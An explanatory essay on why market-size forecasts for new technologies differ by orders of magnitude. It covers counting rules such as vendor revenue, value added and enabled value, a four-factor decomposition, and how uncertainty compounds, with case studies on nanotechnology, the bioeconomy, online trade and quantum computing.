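# Why Market-Size Forecasts for New Technologies Differ by Orders of Magnitude

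## How a market-size forecast is built

A market-size forecast is an estimate of the money connected with a technology in a stated future year. Consultancies, research firms, banks and trade publications issue such forecasts, usually as a headline figure. Forecasts for the same technology often differ tenfold or more, and they can do so even within a single document. McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor 2026* (2026) puts the 2035 market for quantum computing at $43 billion to $71 billion, and the economic value that companies could draw from quantum computing by that year at $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion. The two figures are compatible because they count different things. Other gaps come from different guesses about how many people will buy, how soon and at what price, and forecasts for autonomous vehicles differ on all three.

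### Publishers and users

Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, date the "industry analyst" trade to the 1980s, when a few large management consultancies began to collect and sell information about new computer systems. Specialist research firms followed in the 1990s, and industry analysts grew from a small, mostly North American group of firms to hundreds worldwide. Pollock and Williams studied the biggest, Gartner. According to Gartner's *2025 Annual Report*, the segment that sells research brought in $5.1 billion of the company's $6.5 billion revenue that year and advised more than 13,000 enterprises. Gartner's clients include both executives who buy technology and companies that sell it.

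Buyers can give analysts' opinions a great deal of weight. Pollock and Williams watched an English council choose a system for managing its dealings with residents. Gartner's analysts had never heard of the council's favourite supplier and advised against its proposal. A second analyst later met the supplier and was impressed, but the council still dropped it. The advice concerned one supplier and included no market-size figure, so the case is only indirect evidence of how forecasts influence buyers.

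Investors use the figures more directly. When analysts at the bank Jefferies began rating three listed quantum companies in December 2025, their note to clients gave three market estimates, ranging from $17.4 billion in 2035 to $198 billion in 2040 (Edwards, *Quantum computing could be a $198 billion industry*, 2025).

Governments were the earliest customers for technology forecasts. The US military commissioned a survey of future technology in 1945, and companies took up the practice in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s. The National Academies' chapter *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, which recounts this history, judges a forecast by whether it leads to better decisions than its users would have made without it. Accuracy is desirable by this standard but not strictly necessary, whereas most readers of a headline figure would apply a stricter test.

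### The basic terms

One invented company can carry all the definitions. It makes soil sensors, and this year 1,000 farms each pay it $2,000.

*Vendor revenue* is what the sellers of the technology itself receive, here $2 million. The Quantum Insider's *How big is the quantum computing market?* (2026) uses this measure, counting sales of machines, cloud access, software and services but not what customers gain.

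*Value added* is revenue minus the cost of bought-in inputs. If the sensor company spends $1.2 million on chips, casings and electricity, its value added is $0.8 million, which goes to its staff, its owners and the tax office. Adding companies' sales together can count the same inputs more than once. In an example from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, adding a farmer's sales to a baker's counts the eggs twice, once on their own and once as part of the cake. Value added across all industries sums to GDP, while total sales are higher than GDP. Comparing a forecast of vendor revenue with a country's GDP therefore makes the technology look bigger than it is.

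*Enabled value* is the sales or savings of the technology's users, credited to the technology. If the 1,000 farms save $10 million on water and fertiliser, the sensors' enabled value is $10 million.

*Total addressable market*, or TAM, is the yearly revenue a firm would have if it won every possible customer. If 50,000 farms could use a sensor and each would spend $2,000 a year on it, the TAM is $100 million. Mauboussin and Callahan (2015), in *Total Addressable Market*, a guide for investors from the bank Credit Suisse, count only sales that create value for shareholders, which excludes farms the company could reach only at a loss. Under either definition, a TAM is an upper limit, though the term is easily misapplied to forecasts. In the Jefferies story, the $198 billion appears first as a "total addressable market" and later as McKinsey's revenue projection.

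The *base figure* is the estimate of today's market that a forecast starts from, in this case $2 million. The *compound annual growth rate* is the constant yearly growth that links the base figure to a later one. If the forecast is $8 million in four years, the rate is (8 ÷ 2)^(1/4) − 1, or about 41% a year. The rate depends only on the two end points, so it would be the same if sales stayed flat for three years and quadrupled in the fourth. An error in the base figure changes the forecast by the same proportion. If this year's true figure were $4 million, the same growth rate would give $16 million.

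### Four factors

Any market-size forecast can take the following form:

size = possible adopters × share adopting by the date × yearly spending per adopter × breadth of what is counted

For the sensors this gives 50,000 × 2% × $2,000 × 1 = $2 million. Breadth is the amount the forecaster counts divided by vendor revenue. It equals 1 for vendor revenue itself, 0.4 for the sensor company's value added, and 5 for the farms' savings. A breadth of 5 is realistic, since Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2024) expected quantum computing in 2040 to bring its suppliers $90 billion to $170 billion and to create $450 billion to $850 billion of value, a ratio of 5 at both ends.

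The formula is true by definition. Let N be the number of possible adopters, A the number of actual adopters, R vendor revenue and S the total that the forecaster counts. Then S = N × (A/N) × (R/A) × (S/R), because everything on the right except S cancels. The formula therefore fits every forecast, even if its publisher didn't use it. The difficulty is usually finding values for the four factors.

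Among published methods, Mauboussin and Callahan's is the closest to this one. It multiplies a population, the share of it likely to buy, and the revenue from each buyer. Their example is statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. Of 320 million Americans, about 56 million between 40 and 75 were eligible to consider one, and about 25 million took one. The possible adopters are therefore 56 million and the share adopting is 45%. A forecaster could also start from all 320 million and use 8%, which gives about the same number of buyers. Anyone comparing two forecasts must therefore first put both on the same population, or the first two factors may differ even when the forecasts agree on the number of buyers.

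Forecasts can also miscount people who stop using a product. About half of patients prescribed a lipid-lowering drug, such as a statin, stop taking it within six months, and only a quarter still take it after five years. A forecaster can reasonably treat those who quit as non-adopters or as adopters who spend less. The total will be too high if neither the adoption rate nor the spending per adopter accounts for them, and too low if both do.

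### Top-down and bottom-up

A top-down estimate takes a fraction of a larger total that someone has already measured. The University of Waterloo's how-to guide, *Market Sizing + Analysis*, estimates the market for a vegan ice cream brand by multiplying US ice cream sales by the share of consumers who want plant-based food. The result reflects the prices and buying habits of the existing market, so it doesn't account for vegan ice cream costing twice as much or vegans eating half as much of it.

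A bottom-up estimate counts customers and multiplies that number by what each would spend. *Beachhead Total Addressable Market (TAM)*, a step in an entrepreneurship course developed at MIT, shows how SensAble Technologies did this for the digital sculpting tools it planned to sell to toy designers.

The founders asked Hasbro, Mattel and Fisher-Price how many industrial designers each employed, worked out the number of designers per thousand employees, and used that ratio for toy companies they could not reach. That gave an estimate of 1,500 designers in the United States. Each already needed a clay workbench ($20,000, lasting five years) and a digital workstation ($15,000, lasting three), which cost $4,000 and $5,000 a year, or $9,000 together. Multiplying $9,000 by 1,500 designers gives $13.5 million a year, which the founders rounded to a range of $10 million to $15 million.

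The same course material calls top-down estimates usually too optimistic and bottom-up ones conservative. This is a practitioner's judgement, unsupported by any tally of past forecasts, but there is a plausible explanation. A top-down forecast can assume a share of one percent of a huge industry, which sounds modest, without evidence that any customer will pay. Counting known customers, as bottom-up forecasts do, omits uses nobody has thought of yet. If a technology has no customers yet, the bottom-up method may have to rely on guesses too.

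### Splitting a gap with logarithms

Take two invented forecasts for the same product and the same year.

| Factor | Forecast A | Forecast B | B ÷ A | Share of the gap, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible adopters | 100 million | 200 million | 2 | 17% |
| Share adopting | 20% | 60% | 3 | 27% |
| Yearly spending | $500 | $1,000 | 2 | 17% |
| Breadth | 1 | 5 | 5 | 39% |
| Size | $10 billion | $600 billion | 60 | 100% |

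The 60-fold gap is the product of four factors, 2 × 3 × 2 × 5. The counting rule, or breadth, accounts for the factor of 5, but its share of the $590 billion difference depends on the order in which the four changes are made. Changing the counting rule first takes forecast A from $10 billion to $50 billion, which adds $40 billion, or 7% of the difference. Changing it last, after the other three, takes the forecast from $120 billion to $600 billion, which adds $480 billion, or 81%.

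Logarithms remove the dependence on order because they turn multiplication into addition: log 60 = log 2 + log 3 + log 2 + log 5. Each factor's share is the log of its ratio divided by the log of the total ratio, so the breadth of the counting rule accounts for log 5 ÷ log 60, or about 39%. The base of the logarithm makes no difference. Multiplying each share by the $590 billion gap converts it to dollars, about $232 billion for the counting rule.

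Energy economists have used this method for decades, and *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) is a practical guide to it. *A Logarithmic Mean Divisia Index Decomposition of CO2 Emissions* (2024) applies it to Romania, writing the country's emissions as a chain of ratios that ends in population, much like the four factors here. The split leaves no unexplained remainder, which *What Drives Energy Use?* (2026), a study of American states, lists among the method's main advantages.

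A share can be negative. If forecast B assumed yearly spending of $250, for example, the gap would shrink to 15-fold, with spending contributing −26% and the counting rule 59%. The shares also don't explain why the assumptions differ. Forecaster B may expect more adopters because of a belief about price, but the method would still count adopters and price separately. It can show which difference to examine first, but not which forecaster is right.

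### How uncertainties multiply

So far each factor has been a single number, but forecasters know each one only roughly. Multiplying their best guesses hides how uncertain the product is. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) gives an extreme case from astronomy, where researchers estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying uncertain factors. In its toy example, using single best guesses instead of ranges made the estimated probability that the galaxy has no other civilisations wrong by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

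Market forecasts are tamer. Suppose a forecaster is unsure of each of the four factors by three times either way, so that a central guess of 20% adoption could be anything from about 7% to 60%. Multiplying all four high values gives 81 times the central estimate, but this overstates the range, since the four would rarely all err in the same direction. If they err independently, their spreads combine in logarithms like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

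ln(k) = √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)² + (ln k₄)²]

Here each k measures the uncertainty in a factor or in the product, so k = 3 means a range from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. If all four factors have k = 3, then for the product ln(k) = √4 × ln 3 = ln 9. The product's range therefore runs from a ninth of the estimate to nine times the estimate, an 81-fold difference. A central estimate of $10 billion becomes a range from $1.1 billion to $90 billion. Slob (1994) published the formulae for such calculations in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* and pointed out that a desk calculator is enough to use them.

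Forecasts can therefore differ widely without any bias. If the ninefold range covers 90% of the possibilities and two honest forecasters each draw a number from it independently, their numbers will differ tenfold or more in over one case in five. Among ten forecasters, the highest and lowest numbers will typically be about 60 times apart. The gap grows further if one forecaster reports the average of the range and another its midpoint, because a few very large outcomes pull the average up. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, works out the ninefold case and finds that a midpoint of 50 gives an average of 122. At that ratio, one forecaster could report a $10 billion market and another a $24 billion market from the same evidence.

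The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the errors in the four factors are independent. A technology that works unusually well will probably win more adopters and also earn more from each, and linked errors like these widen the range. If all four factors moved in perfect step, the product would be uncertain by a factor of 81 in either direction, or 6,561-fold from low to high. Price can narrow the range, because a lower price brings in more buyers.

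The calculation also assumes that each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so a third of the central guess is as likely as three times it. UT Austin's *Lognormal Distribution* explains that products of many independent factors tend towards this shape, but this calculation has only four factors. An adoption share cannot exceed 100%, so if the central guess is 60%, the true share cannot be three times as high. A lognormal factor is also never zero, so the calculation does not allow for technologies that never reach the market, as some don't.

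Finally, all four ranges must express the same level of confidence, such as 90%, and the result then holds at that level. Britton and colleagues warn that experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values nearer the 25th and 75th. If they gave exactly the 25th and 75th, a stated threefold uncertainty would really be about fifteenfold.

Published ranges look narrow by comparison. McKinsey's *The Year of Quantum* (2025) gave a range of $28 billion to $72 billion for quantum computing in 2035 and attributed the spread to technical progress, adoption rates and scaling. Each end of that range is a factor of 1.6 from the geometric midpoint of about $45 billion. If the three factors were independent and equally uncertain, each would be uncertain by only about 30%, even though the forecast looked ten years ahead and quantum computers still had little commercial use.

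## What is counted as the market

A forecaster has to decide which products belong to a technology and which money to count for each product. These decisions are easy to confuse. Someone sizing the nanotechnology market must decide whether a computer chip with extremely fine wiring is a nanotechnology product. If it is, they must also decide whether to count the price of the chip or the price of the laptop that contains it. In the four-factor formula, the choice of products changes the number of adopters and their spending, while the choice of money determines the breadth factor. Either choice can change the total more than tenfold, even before the forecaster estimates growth.

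### The trillion-dollar nanotechnology forecasts

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at scales below 100 nanometres, where materials take on properties they lack in bulk. In 2000 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) estimated that the market would exceed $1 trillion a year by 2015, a figure it published in March 2001. Its analysts based the estimate on industrial research in the United States, Japan and Western Europe, and counted products in which nanotechnology would play a key part. Roco (2012), the NSF's senior adviser on nanotechnology, later described the same estimate as covering final products "incorporating" nanotechnology and extended it to $3 trillion by 2020. The later description is looser, since a car can incorporate a nanomaterial that makes very little difference to it.

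Cientifica, a British consultancy, gave a higher forecast of $1.5 trillion for 2015 without semiconductors and $2.95 trillion with them. In Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, Michael Berger noted that, according to the body of Cientifica's report, these totals count the full value of the products, not just the value of the nanotechnology in them. Cientifica gave the example of a drug that costs $100 a dose and contains ten cents' worth of nanomaterial.

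Suppose a manufacturer sells a million of those doses. The market for the nanomaterial is $100,000, but under Cientifica's rule the nanotechnology market is $100 million. Both figures cover the same doses, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from how broadly the market is defined.

A third measure, which lies between these two, counts only the extra amount buyers pay for the improvement. Lux Research, a New York analyst firm, estimated in 2006 that products containing nanotechnology sold for 11% more on average than comparable products without it. At that premium, an ordinary version of the drug would cost about $90, so buyers pay roughly $10 a dose for the improvement, or $10 million for the million doses. The other $90 a dose is *displaced spending*, money that moves to the new technology from the product it replaces.

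Lux forecast in 2004 that sales would reach $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15% of the world's manufacturing output. If the 11% premium had held until then, about $258 billion would have been extra spending and the rest would have displaced other spending. The premium came from an early and mixed set of goods, including antimicrobial refrigerators, so the $258 billion indicates only the rough size of the difference.

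Nordan (2008), then president of Lux, explained the company's method to a US Senate committee in *Change Required for the National Nanotechnology Initiative as Commercialization Eclipses Discovery*. Some companies make raw nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, others turn them into intermediate products such as coatings and memory chips, and others build those into cars, phones and medicines. Lux's total is the sum of sales at all three stages. The trade magazine Assembly reported that raw nanomaterials made up only $13 billion, or 0.5%, of the $2.6 trillion.

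Adding the stages together is double counting, because a dollar's worth of nanotubes enters the total at each stage. The effect is small here. In Lux's estimate for 2004, finished goods accounted for $12 billion of a total just under $13 billion, so the two earlier stages added less than a tenth. Nearly all the inflation comes from counting the full value of cars and drugs.

Counting only value added would remove the double counting, and Lux published that figure too. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's review of the US government's nanotechnology programme, gave it as $920 billion, or 2% of world GDP, and reported that the review committee could not verify the basis of Lux's numbers. Even in the $920 billion figure, everything the makers of these goods add is attributed to nanotechnology, including the work of fitting seats into a car that has a nanoparticle coating.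 Lux expected emerging nanotechnology to be in 21% of cars, 23% of drugs and every computer by 2014.

BCC Research, another market research firm, counted only sales of nanotechnology itself, mostly materials and tools. It forecast just over $26 billion for 2015, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Auxiliary Information on 2011 Testimony* (2011).

| Forecaster | Year | What the total covers | Size |
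|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 2014 | Nanomaterials only | $13 billion |
| BCC | 2015 | Nanotechnology itself, mostly materials and tools | $26 billion |
| Lux | 2014 | Value added in products containing emerging nanotechnology | $920 billion |
| NSF | 2015 | Products in which nanotechnology plays a key part | $1 trillion |
| Cientifica | 2015 | Full price of products, without semiconductors and electronics | $1.5 trillion |
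| Lux | 2014 | Sales at all three stages | $2.6 trillion |
| Cientifica | 2015 | Full price of products, with semiconductors and electronics | $2.95 trillion |

The highest figure is 227 times the lowest. Lux's own figures differ by a factor of 200 under the same assumptions about how many cars and drugs would contain nanomaterials.

Berger tested the full-price rule by applying it to an old technology. American firms sell $2 billion to $3 billion of colour pigments a year for use in paint, ink, plastics, cosmetics and paper. By the nanotechnology analysts' method, which nobody uses for the pigment industry, the market for "pigment-enabled products" would be worth many hundreds of billions of dollars.

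The NSF's forecast did come true early, though, by its own rule for what to count. A later Lux survey, carried out with NSF funding, put worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products at $339 billion in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013, according to the magazine Lab Manager. The market for nanomaterials themselves was worth a few tens of billions of dollars at most, far less than a company planning to sell them might have expected from the forecast.

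### Chips, old materials and the edge of a technology

Counting products at full price explains most of the nanotechnology range, but not the twofold gap between Cientifica's two totals. That gap exists because only one of the totals includes semiconductors and electronics. Chipmakers had been shrinking their circuits for decades, and once the features fell below 100 nanometres, the chips met the definition of nanotechnology. The gap varies by year. In the figures that Jusko printed in the magazine IndustryWeek, including chips and electronics raises Cientifica's 2007 market from $83 billion to $135 billion, and its 2012 market from $263 billion to $693 billion.

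Estimates also differ in whether they count materials that were in use long before the technology got its name. Lux estimated that nanotechnology sales totalled $158 billion in 2004, but 92% of that came from what it called established technology, such as high-strength alloys and the porous minerals known as zeolites, which industry had used for decades. Sales from emerging nanotechnology were less than $13 billion. In a notice carried by PR Newswire, BCC also attributed the spread of published estimates to whether they included older materials, such as the carbon black in car tyres and the silver in photographic film.

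Analysts of the period disagreed about whether there was a nanotechnology market to measure. Forman (2005) asked four of them. Thomas Abraham of BCC's parent company counted every material below 100 nanometres and every technology that used one in its components. Jim Walker of Gartner's semiconductor group used "nanotechnology" only for manufacturing that builds things up at the nanoscale, and thought most people misused the word. Kimberly Allen of the research firm iSuppli rejected any definition by length, because nobody speaks of a market for objects about one metre in size. Allen has the better argument if a market means products that compete with each other, because sunscreens and battery electrodes can both contain nanoscale materials but do not compete.

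The size of a loosely defined market is uncertain even for past years. In April 2008 Nordan told the Senate that about $88 billion of 2007 manufacturing output contained emerging nanotechnology. That August, IndustryWeek's *Nanotechnology's Commercial Impact* (2008) gave Lux's new estimate for 2007 as $147 billion, 67% more. Better data or a wider definition could account for the change. Either way, forecasts based on the two figures would start from different values for a year that was already over.

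Where the boundary is drawn can also make a market seem to shrink. Lux's later survey put US revenue from nano-enabled products at $318 billion in 2013. *Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023) gives an estimate of $67 billion to $83 billion for 2022, made by the Parnin Group, a consultancy, for the government's nanotechnology programme. The estimate was lower because Parnin left out most large companies for which nanotechnology is only part of the business. When it added the chip industry, the estimate rose to between $268 billion and $297 billion.

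### The bioeconomy

Government statisticians, who don't sell market reports, have the same difficulty defining the bioeconomy. The word covers economic activity that draws on living things or on the life sciences, and no standard industry code matches it. In 2022 a US executive order required the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) to find out whether it could measure the bioeconomy. The resulting BEA paper, *Developing a National Measure of the Economic Contributions of the Bioeconomy* (Highfill and Chambers, 2023), describes three competing ideas of what the bioeconomy is.

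One definition of the bioeconomy, common in the United States, counts biotechnology products that exist because of recent discoveries in the life sciences, especially genetic engineering. A second, common in Europe, counts biological resources, including farming, forestry and everything people make from plants and animals. A third, ecological definition counts only sustainable production, so it can exclude the genetically engineered crops that are central to the first.

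Highfill and Chambers gave no dollar figure. They concluded that the BEA could probably build a broad account covering all three ideas, but not a continuing narrow one for biotechnology alone, because suitable data did not exist and nobody had settled when an innovation becomes ordinary practice. Many users of the statistics want the narrow measure because agriculture is so large that it hides the growth of newer industries in a broad one. A 2025 executive order cancelled the 2022 one.

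*The U.S. Biomanufacturing Economy* (Thomas, 2023), by an economist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides an official comparison of a broad and a narrow definition of biomanufacturing. It applies both to American manufacturing in 2019, using the same accounting. The broad definition covers making anything from biological material. The narrow one covers products that depend on growing biological material or altering it by more than mechanical means. The report gives each total with and without the value added by suppliers.

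| US manufacturing, 2019 | Narrow | Broad | Broad ÷ narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added by the manufacturers | $94.6 billion | $438.8 billion | 4.6 |
| Including suppliers and other indirect effects | $259.9 billion | $1,363.8 billion | 5.2 |

Food, drink and tobacco account for about two-thirds of the gap in the first row, contributing $240 billion to the broad total and $7 billion to the narrow one. The broad definition of the bioeconomy includes cigarette factories, while the narrow one excludes most bakeries and breweries.

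The largest figure in the table is 14 times the smallest, even though every figure is value added for the same year and from the same statistical system. Thomas also listed the Census Bureau's version of value added, which does not deduct services that a factory buys, such as advertising. On that measure the broad total was $725.8 billion in 2020, so a forecaster who reports value added still has a choice of official definitions.

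Definitions are also easy to misread. The National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) lists ethanol at $8.4 billion, biological drugs at $31.1 billion and other drugs at $93.4 billion among its industries, but Thomas wrote that its earlier estimate leaves out fuels and pharmaceuticals.

The Academies' committee put the US bioeconomy at $402.5 billion in 2016, or 2.2% of GDP. It then added indirect effects (the activity of firms that supply and distribute the products) and induced effects (spending by people who earn money in all these firms), which raised the total to $959.2 billion, or 5.1% of GDP. To get the larger figure, the committee multiplied private activity by 2.5 and public and non-profit activity by 1.7. It took both multipliers from earlier studies of how industries buy from each other and presented the result as a rough estimate.

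Multipliers cause double counting. If every industry multiplied its value added by 2.5, their combined total would be 2.5 times GDP. The wages a supplier pays would be counted in its own total and again in each customer's. Highfill and Chambers warn against reading the indirect and induced amounts as a direct result of the original spending. Suppliers and staff would usually have found other work. They also warn against summing the BEA's special accounts, because one product can appear in several of them.

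In its table, the committee also estimated how large each industry's biological share could become with existing technology. Biological drugs would rise from $31.1 billion in 2016 to $99.6 billion, displacing other drugs, which would fall from $93.4 billion to $24.9 billion. Total drug spending would stay at $124.5 billion. A forecast of biological drugs alone could therefore show the market tripling, while a forecast of all drugs would show no growth.

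Policy documents keep using figures from different points in this range. The Council on Competitiveness (2026), an American business and research group, cites a GDP contribution of just over $210 billion, less than a quarter of the Academies' widest figure for a decade earlier.

### Online trade between businesses

Disagreement over the size of the bioeconomy is mostly about which industries to include. Forecasts of business-to-business internet trade from around 2000 raise the question of what money to count. Forrester Research forecast that companies worldwide would sell each other $2.9 trillion of goods and services online in 2003, having earlier forecast $1.6 trillion. Gartner forecast $7.29 trillion for 2004. A columnist in E-Commerce Times compared the numbers and described the disbelief of an editor who thought $7.29 trillion was surely more than the GDP of the United States.

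It was not, since American GDP was then close to $10 trillion. The comparison would have proved little anyway, because the forecasts measured *gross transaction value*, the total price of all sales, whereas GDP counts only the value each seller adds.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a car bearing to a distributor for $100, the distributor sells it to a regional wholesaler for $110, and the wholesaler sells it to a carmaker for $120. All three sales go through an online marketplace that charges the seller 2%.

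| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gross transaction value | $100 + $110 + $120 | $330 |
| Price the carmaker pays | | $120 |
| Markups of the two traders | $10 + $10 | $20 |
| Marketplace's revenue | 2% of $330 | $6.60 |

A bearing worth $120 adds $330 to internet trade because it is counted at each of three sales. The marketplace company, which sells the new technology, earns $6.60. Breadth, the ratio of the trade to that revenue, is therefore 50 before counting any savings to users.

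Transaction value is also an odd measure of progress, because it can fall when buyers gain. Suppose the carmaker uses the internet to find the manufacturer and buys the bearing directly for $100. The carmaker saves $20, the sort of gain that enthusiasts for online trade had promised, but transaction value falls from $330 to $100. A forecast in this unit is therefore higher if firms move their existing chains of resale online than if they use the internet to shorten them.

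Most of the trade was also spending that had moved from other channels. Carmakers bought bearings by telephone and fax before they bought them on a website. An accurate forecast of transaction value would have shown how much purchasing would move online, which matters to a company that sells purchasing software, but not how much richer the move would make anyone.

The US Census Bureau later recorded about $1.6 trillion of electronic sales by American manufacturers and wholesalers in 2003. This figure is an imperfect check on a worldwide forecast because it covers one country, includes orders over private computer networks that large firms had used since before the web, and counts goods twice if both the manufacturer and the wholesaler sell them electronically. Forrester's forecast was probably too high, since it would have required the rest of the world to trade about $1.3 trillion online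 without the private networks, nearly as much as the United States. Gartner's was almost certainly far too high, since it would have required the rest of the world to trade roughly three times as much as the United States, which was then well ahead in online business.

In a different official series, from the BEA, Highfill and Chambers show $643 billion of gross output from business-to-business e-commerce in 2021, less than a tenth of what Gartner expected for 2004. This gap doesn't show that Gartner was wrong, because national accounts count only a wholesaler's markup as its output. In the bearing example, they would record the traders' $20 and leave out the price of the goods themselves.

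Scope also affected forecasts of consumer sales. Keenan Vision published the highest forecast of online shopping for the coming year, $117 billion, and included adult entertainment and other categories that most firms omitted.

Researchers at the University of Texas tried to size the whole "Internet Economy" in 1999, in a study that Cisco funded. Cisco made the routers that direct internet traffic. The researchers added up the 1998 revenue of American companies in four groups:

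- infrastructure such as networks, routers and computers, about $115 billion
- software and consulting, about $56 billion
- intermediaries such as portals, online brokers and advertising sellers, about $58 billion
- goods and services sold online, about $102 billion

The groups add up to $331 billion. Some companies belonged to more than one group, so the researchers removed the overlap and published a total of about $301 billion, along with 1.2 million jobs.

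The study's correction removed companies that appeared twice, but it could not remove money that was counted twice. When an online bookshop sold a $20 book and spent $2 of that on servers, the study counted $20 as commerce and $2 as infrastructure. It also attributed the whole price of the book to the internet, as the nanotechnology analysts attributed the whole price of the drug to nanotechnology. The infrastructure total is close to the revenue of vendors like Cisco, while the commerce total is mostly the sales of companies that used Cisco's products.

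### Three layers in quantum computing

Current quantum computing forecasts mix the same measures. The Quantum Insider's *Why do quantum market size estimates differ so much?* (2026) groups these measures into layers. The narrowest is vendor revenue, which forecasts for 2030 put at about $4 billion to $20 billion. A wider layer includes suppliers, jobs and effects on GDP, as the Academies' multipliers did for the bioeconomy. The widest is end-user value, another name for enabled value, which forecasts put in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. The Quantum Insider, which sells market data, estimates that end-user value can be 10 to 50 times vendor revenue. BCG's ratio of 5 is below that range and McKinsey's two figures for 2035, at 30 or more, are within it, so converting one layer into another with a single ratio could give a result several times too high or too low.

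It advises companies selling quantum products to use vendor revenue and companies considering buying them to use end-user value, and it advises everyone against adding the two. The last point follows from the definitions, because a careful estimate of a bank's gain already subtracts what the bank pays for computing time.

Forecasts for the same layer can also differ widely. Grand View Research and MarketsandMarkets, which both sell reports, forecast vendor revenue in 2030 of $4.24 billion and $20.20 billion, a 4.8-fold gap. MarketsandMarkets starts from $3.52 billion in 2025 and assumes growth of 41.8% a year. Grand View assumes 20.5%, which implies about $1.67 billion in 2025, given its 2030 figure. The starting points differ by a factor of 2.1 and the five years of growth by a factor of 2.3, so on a logarithmic scale the starting points account for 48% of the gap. Two firms measuring the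 same sales in the same year should not differ twofold, so they probably counted different products or made different guesses about private companies' sales.

Differences in scope can also make forecasts look closer than they are. For 2035, Yole, a French research firm, forecasts $17.4 billion, and The Quantum Insider forecasts $15.2 billion. Yole's figure covers all quantum technologies, including sensors and secure communication, while The Quantum Insider's covers computing alone. Matching the scope may widen the gap, although The Quantum Insider argues the opposite. If a third of Yole's total were sensors and communication, its figure for computing would be $11.6 billion, and the gap would grow from 14% to 31%.

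For other technologies as well, the largest headline figures come from counting the widest layers of the market. One example is the $7 trillion "passenger economy" forecast for self-driving vehicles. The question of what is counted also applies to the addressable markets that AI firms quote.

### When a broad count is the right one

Vendor revenue leaves out most of what users gain from a technology, which for many purposes is what matters. If a cheap additive doubles the life of a car battery, for example, the additive's makers may earn very little while drivers save a great deal, and competition among the makers will push their revenue lower still. Nordan made a similar case for Lux's method, arguing that nanotechnology would affect the economy through what manufacturers did with the materials, not through sales of the materials. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute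 Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* took up the argument after critics of the trillion-dollar forecasts welcomed BCC's $26 billion figure as the truth at last.

Value added can also miss gains. The Academies' committee noted that if biofuel replaces an equal value of petrol, GDP may not change, whatever the benefit to the environment. To capture such gains, some forecasters include *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. The McKinsey Global Institute's 2020 estimate of the future effect of biotechnology included consumer surplus as well as health and environmental benefits. Highfill and Chambers point out that this makes McKinsey's numbers not comparable with the BEA's, and that economists have no agreed way to measure consumer surplus. It also does not appear in company accounts, so readers cannot use them to check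 the forecast later.

What to count should depend on the decision the number is meant to inform. A hospital considering buying a quantum computer cares about its own savings. A government deciding whether to fund research should count the gains to everyone, including those that no company can charge for. An investor in a supplier needs vendor revenue, and a broader count can badly mislead them. Berger described the pitch that a nanomaterials company needs only 0.1% of a trillion-dollar market to earn $1 billion. The same share of BCC's market would earn it $26 million.

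For a government, the right broad count is the difference the technology makes, which is rarely the same as the total sales of every product that involves it. Kiley compared close to $1 trillion in revenue at nanotechnology companies over two decades with about $40 billion in federal research spending, and concluded that the revenue dwarfed the investment. But the companies spent most of that revenue on wages, materials and equipment, and some of them would have sold something else without the research. The public return is what remains after subtracting those expenses and what the companies would have earned anyway. It could still be many times $40 billion, particularly if users gained more than they paid, but the revenue total is not enough to show that.

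The price premium is a workable substitute when nobody can measure the gain directly. In the drug example, buyers who chose the $100 dose over a $90 alternative must have valued the improvement at $10 or more, so $10 is a lower limit on their gross benefit. Part of that $10 may cover the extra cost of making the better version. The premium is a hundred times the value of the nanomaterial and a tenth of the headline figure.

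Counting a product's full price is sometimes fair because the product could not exist without the technology. Parnin's categories include messenger RNA vaccines, which need nanoscale fat particles to carry the RNA into cells. By contrast, the Chevrolet Impala that Berger cites from Lux's count would still be a car without its nanoparticles. But the vaccines could not exist without genetic engineering either, so a bioeconomy forecaster can count their full price on equally good grounds. Each total is defensible by itself, but adding the two markets together would count every dose twice.

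## Growth rates and adoption curves

Forecasters who count the same products and the same money can still differ tenfold, because each must also choose a base figure and a growth rate. Online shopping in the United States is a good case for studying both choices because government statisticians later measured what consumers spent. In 2004, 93% of electronic commerce was trade between businesses, so consumer shopping was a small part of it.

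### Forecasting American online shopping

In 1995 the research firm Jupiter Communications forecast that consumers would spend $3.1 billion online in 1998, and Forrester forecast $2.3 billion. Elon University's database of early internet predictions puts actual spending at more than $13 billion, a figure from a 1999 magazine article by Evan Schwartz. If that is right, consumers spent four to six times what the firms forecast.

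Schwartz's figure is itself doubtful. It matches BCG's $13 billion estimate for Shop.org, a trade association of online retailers, which was based on a survey of 127 companies. According to ClickZ's *Internet Retailing Expected to Hit $13 Billion in Revenue*, BCG had found only $4.4 billion of sales in the first half of 1998, so most of the $13 billion was still a forecast. Computerworld called it one of the most optimistic figures yet and listed travel and stock trading among the main categories. The U.S. Census Bureau, which counts neither as retail, later put 1998 online sales at $5.0 billion. By that count, Jupiter was too low by a factor of 1.6 and Forrester by a factor of 2.2.

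Forrester also underestimated the number of internet users. In 1995 it forecast 34.9 million worldwide by 1998, but Schwartz put the actual number at more than 100 million. An error of that size in the number of possible customers could explain much of the error in sales.

By the end of 1999, the firms still disagreed about the size of that year's market. Forrester estimated $20.2 billion. BCG's final figure was $33.1 billion, according to ClickZ's *Maybe the End Can Wait*. The Direct Marketing Association estimated $3.9 billion, according to NYU marketing professor Joel Steckel, who compared the published estimates in NYU Stern's *Forecasting Online Shopping*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 1999* gave $15 billion.

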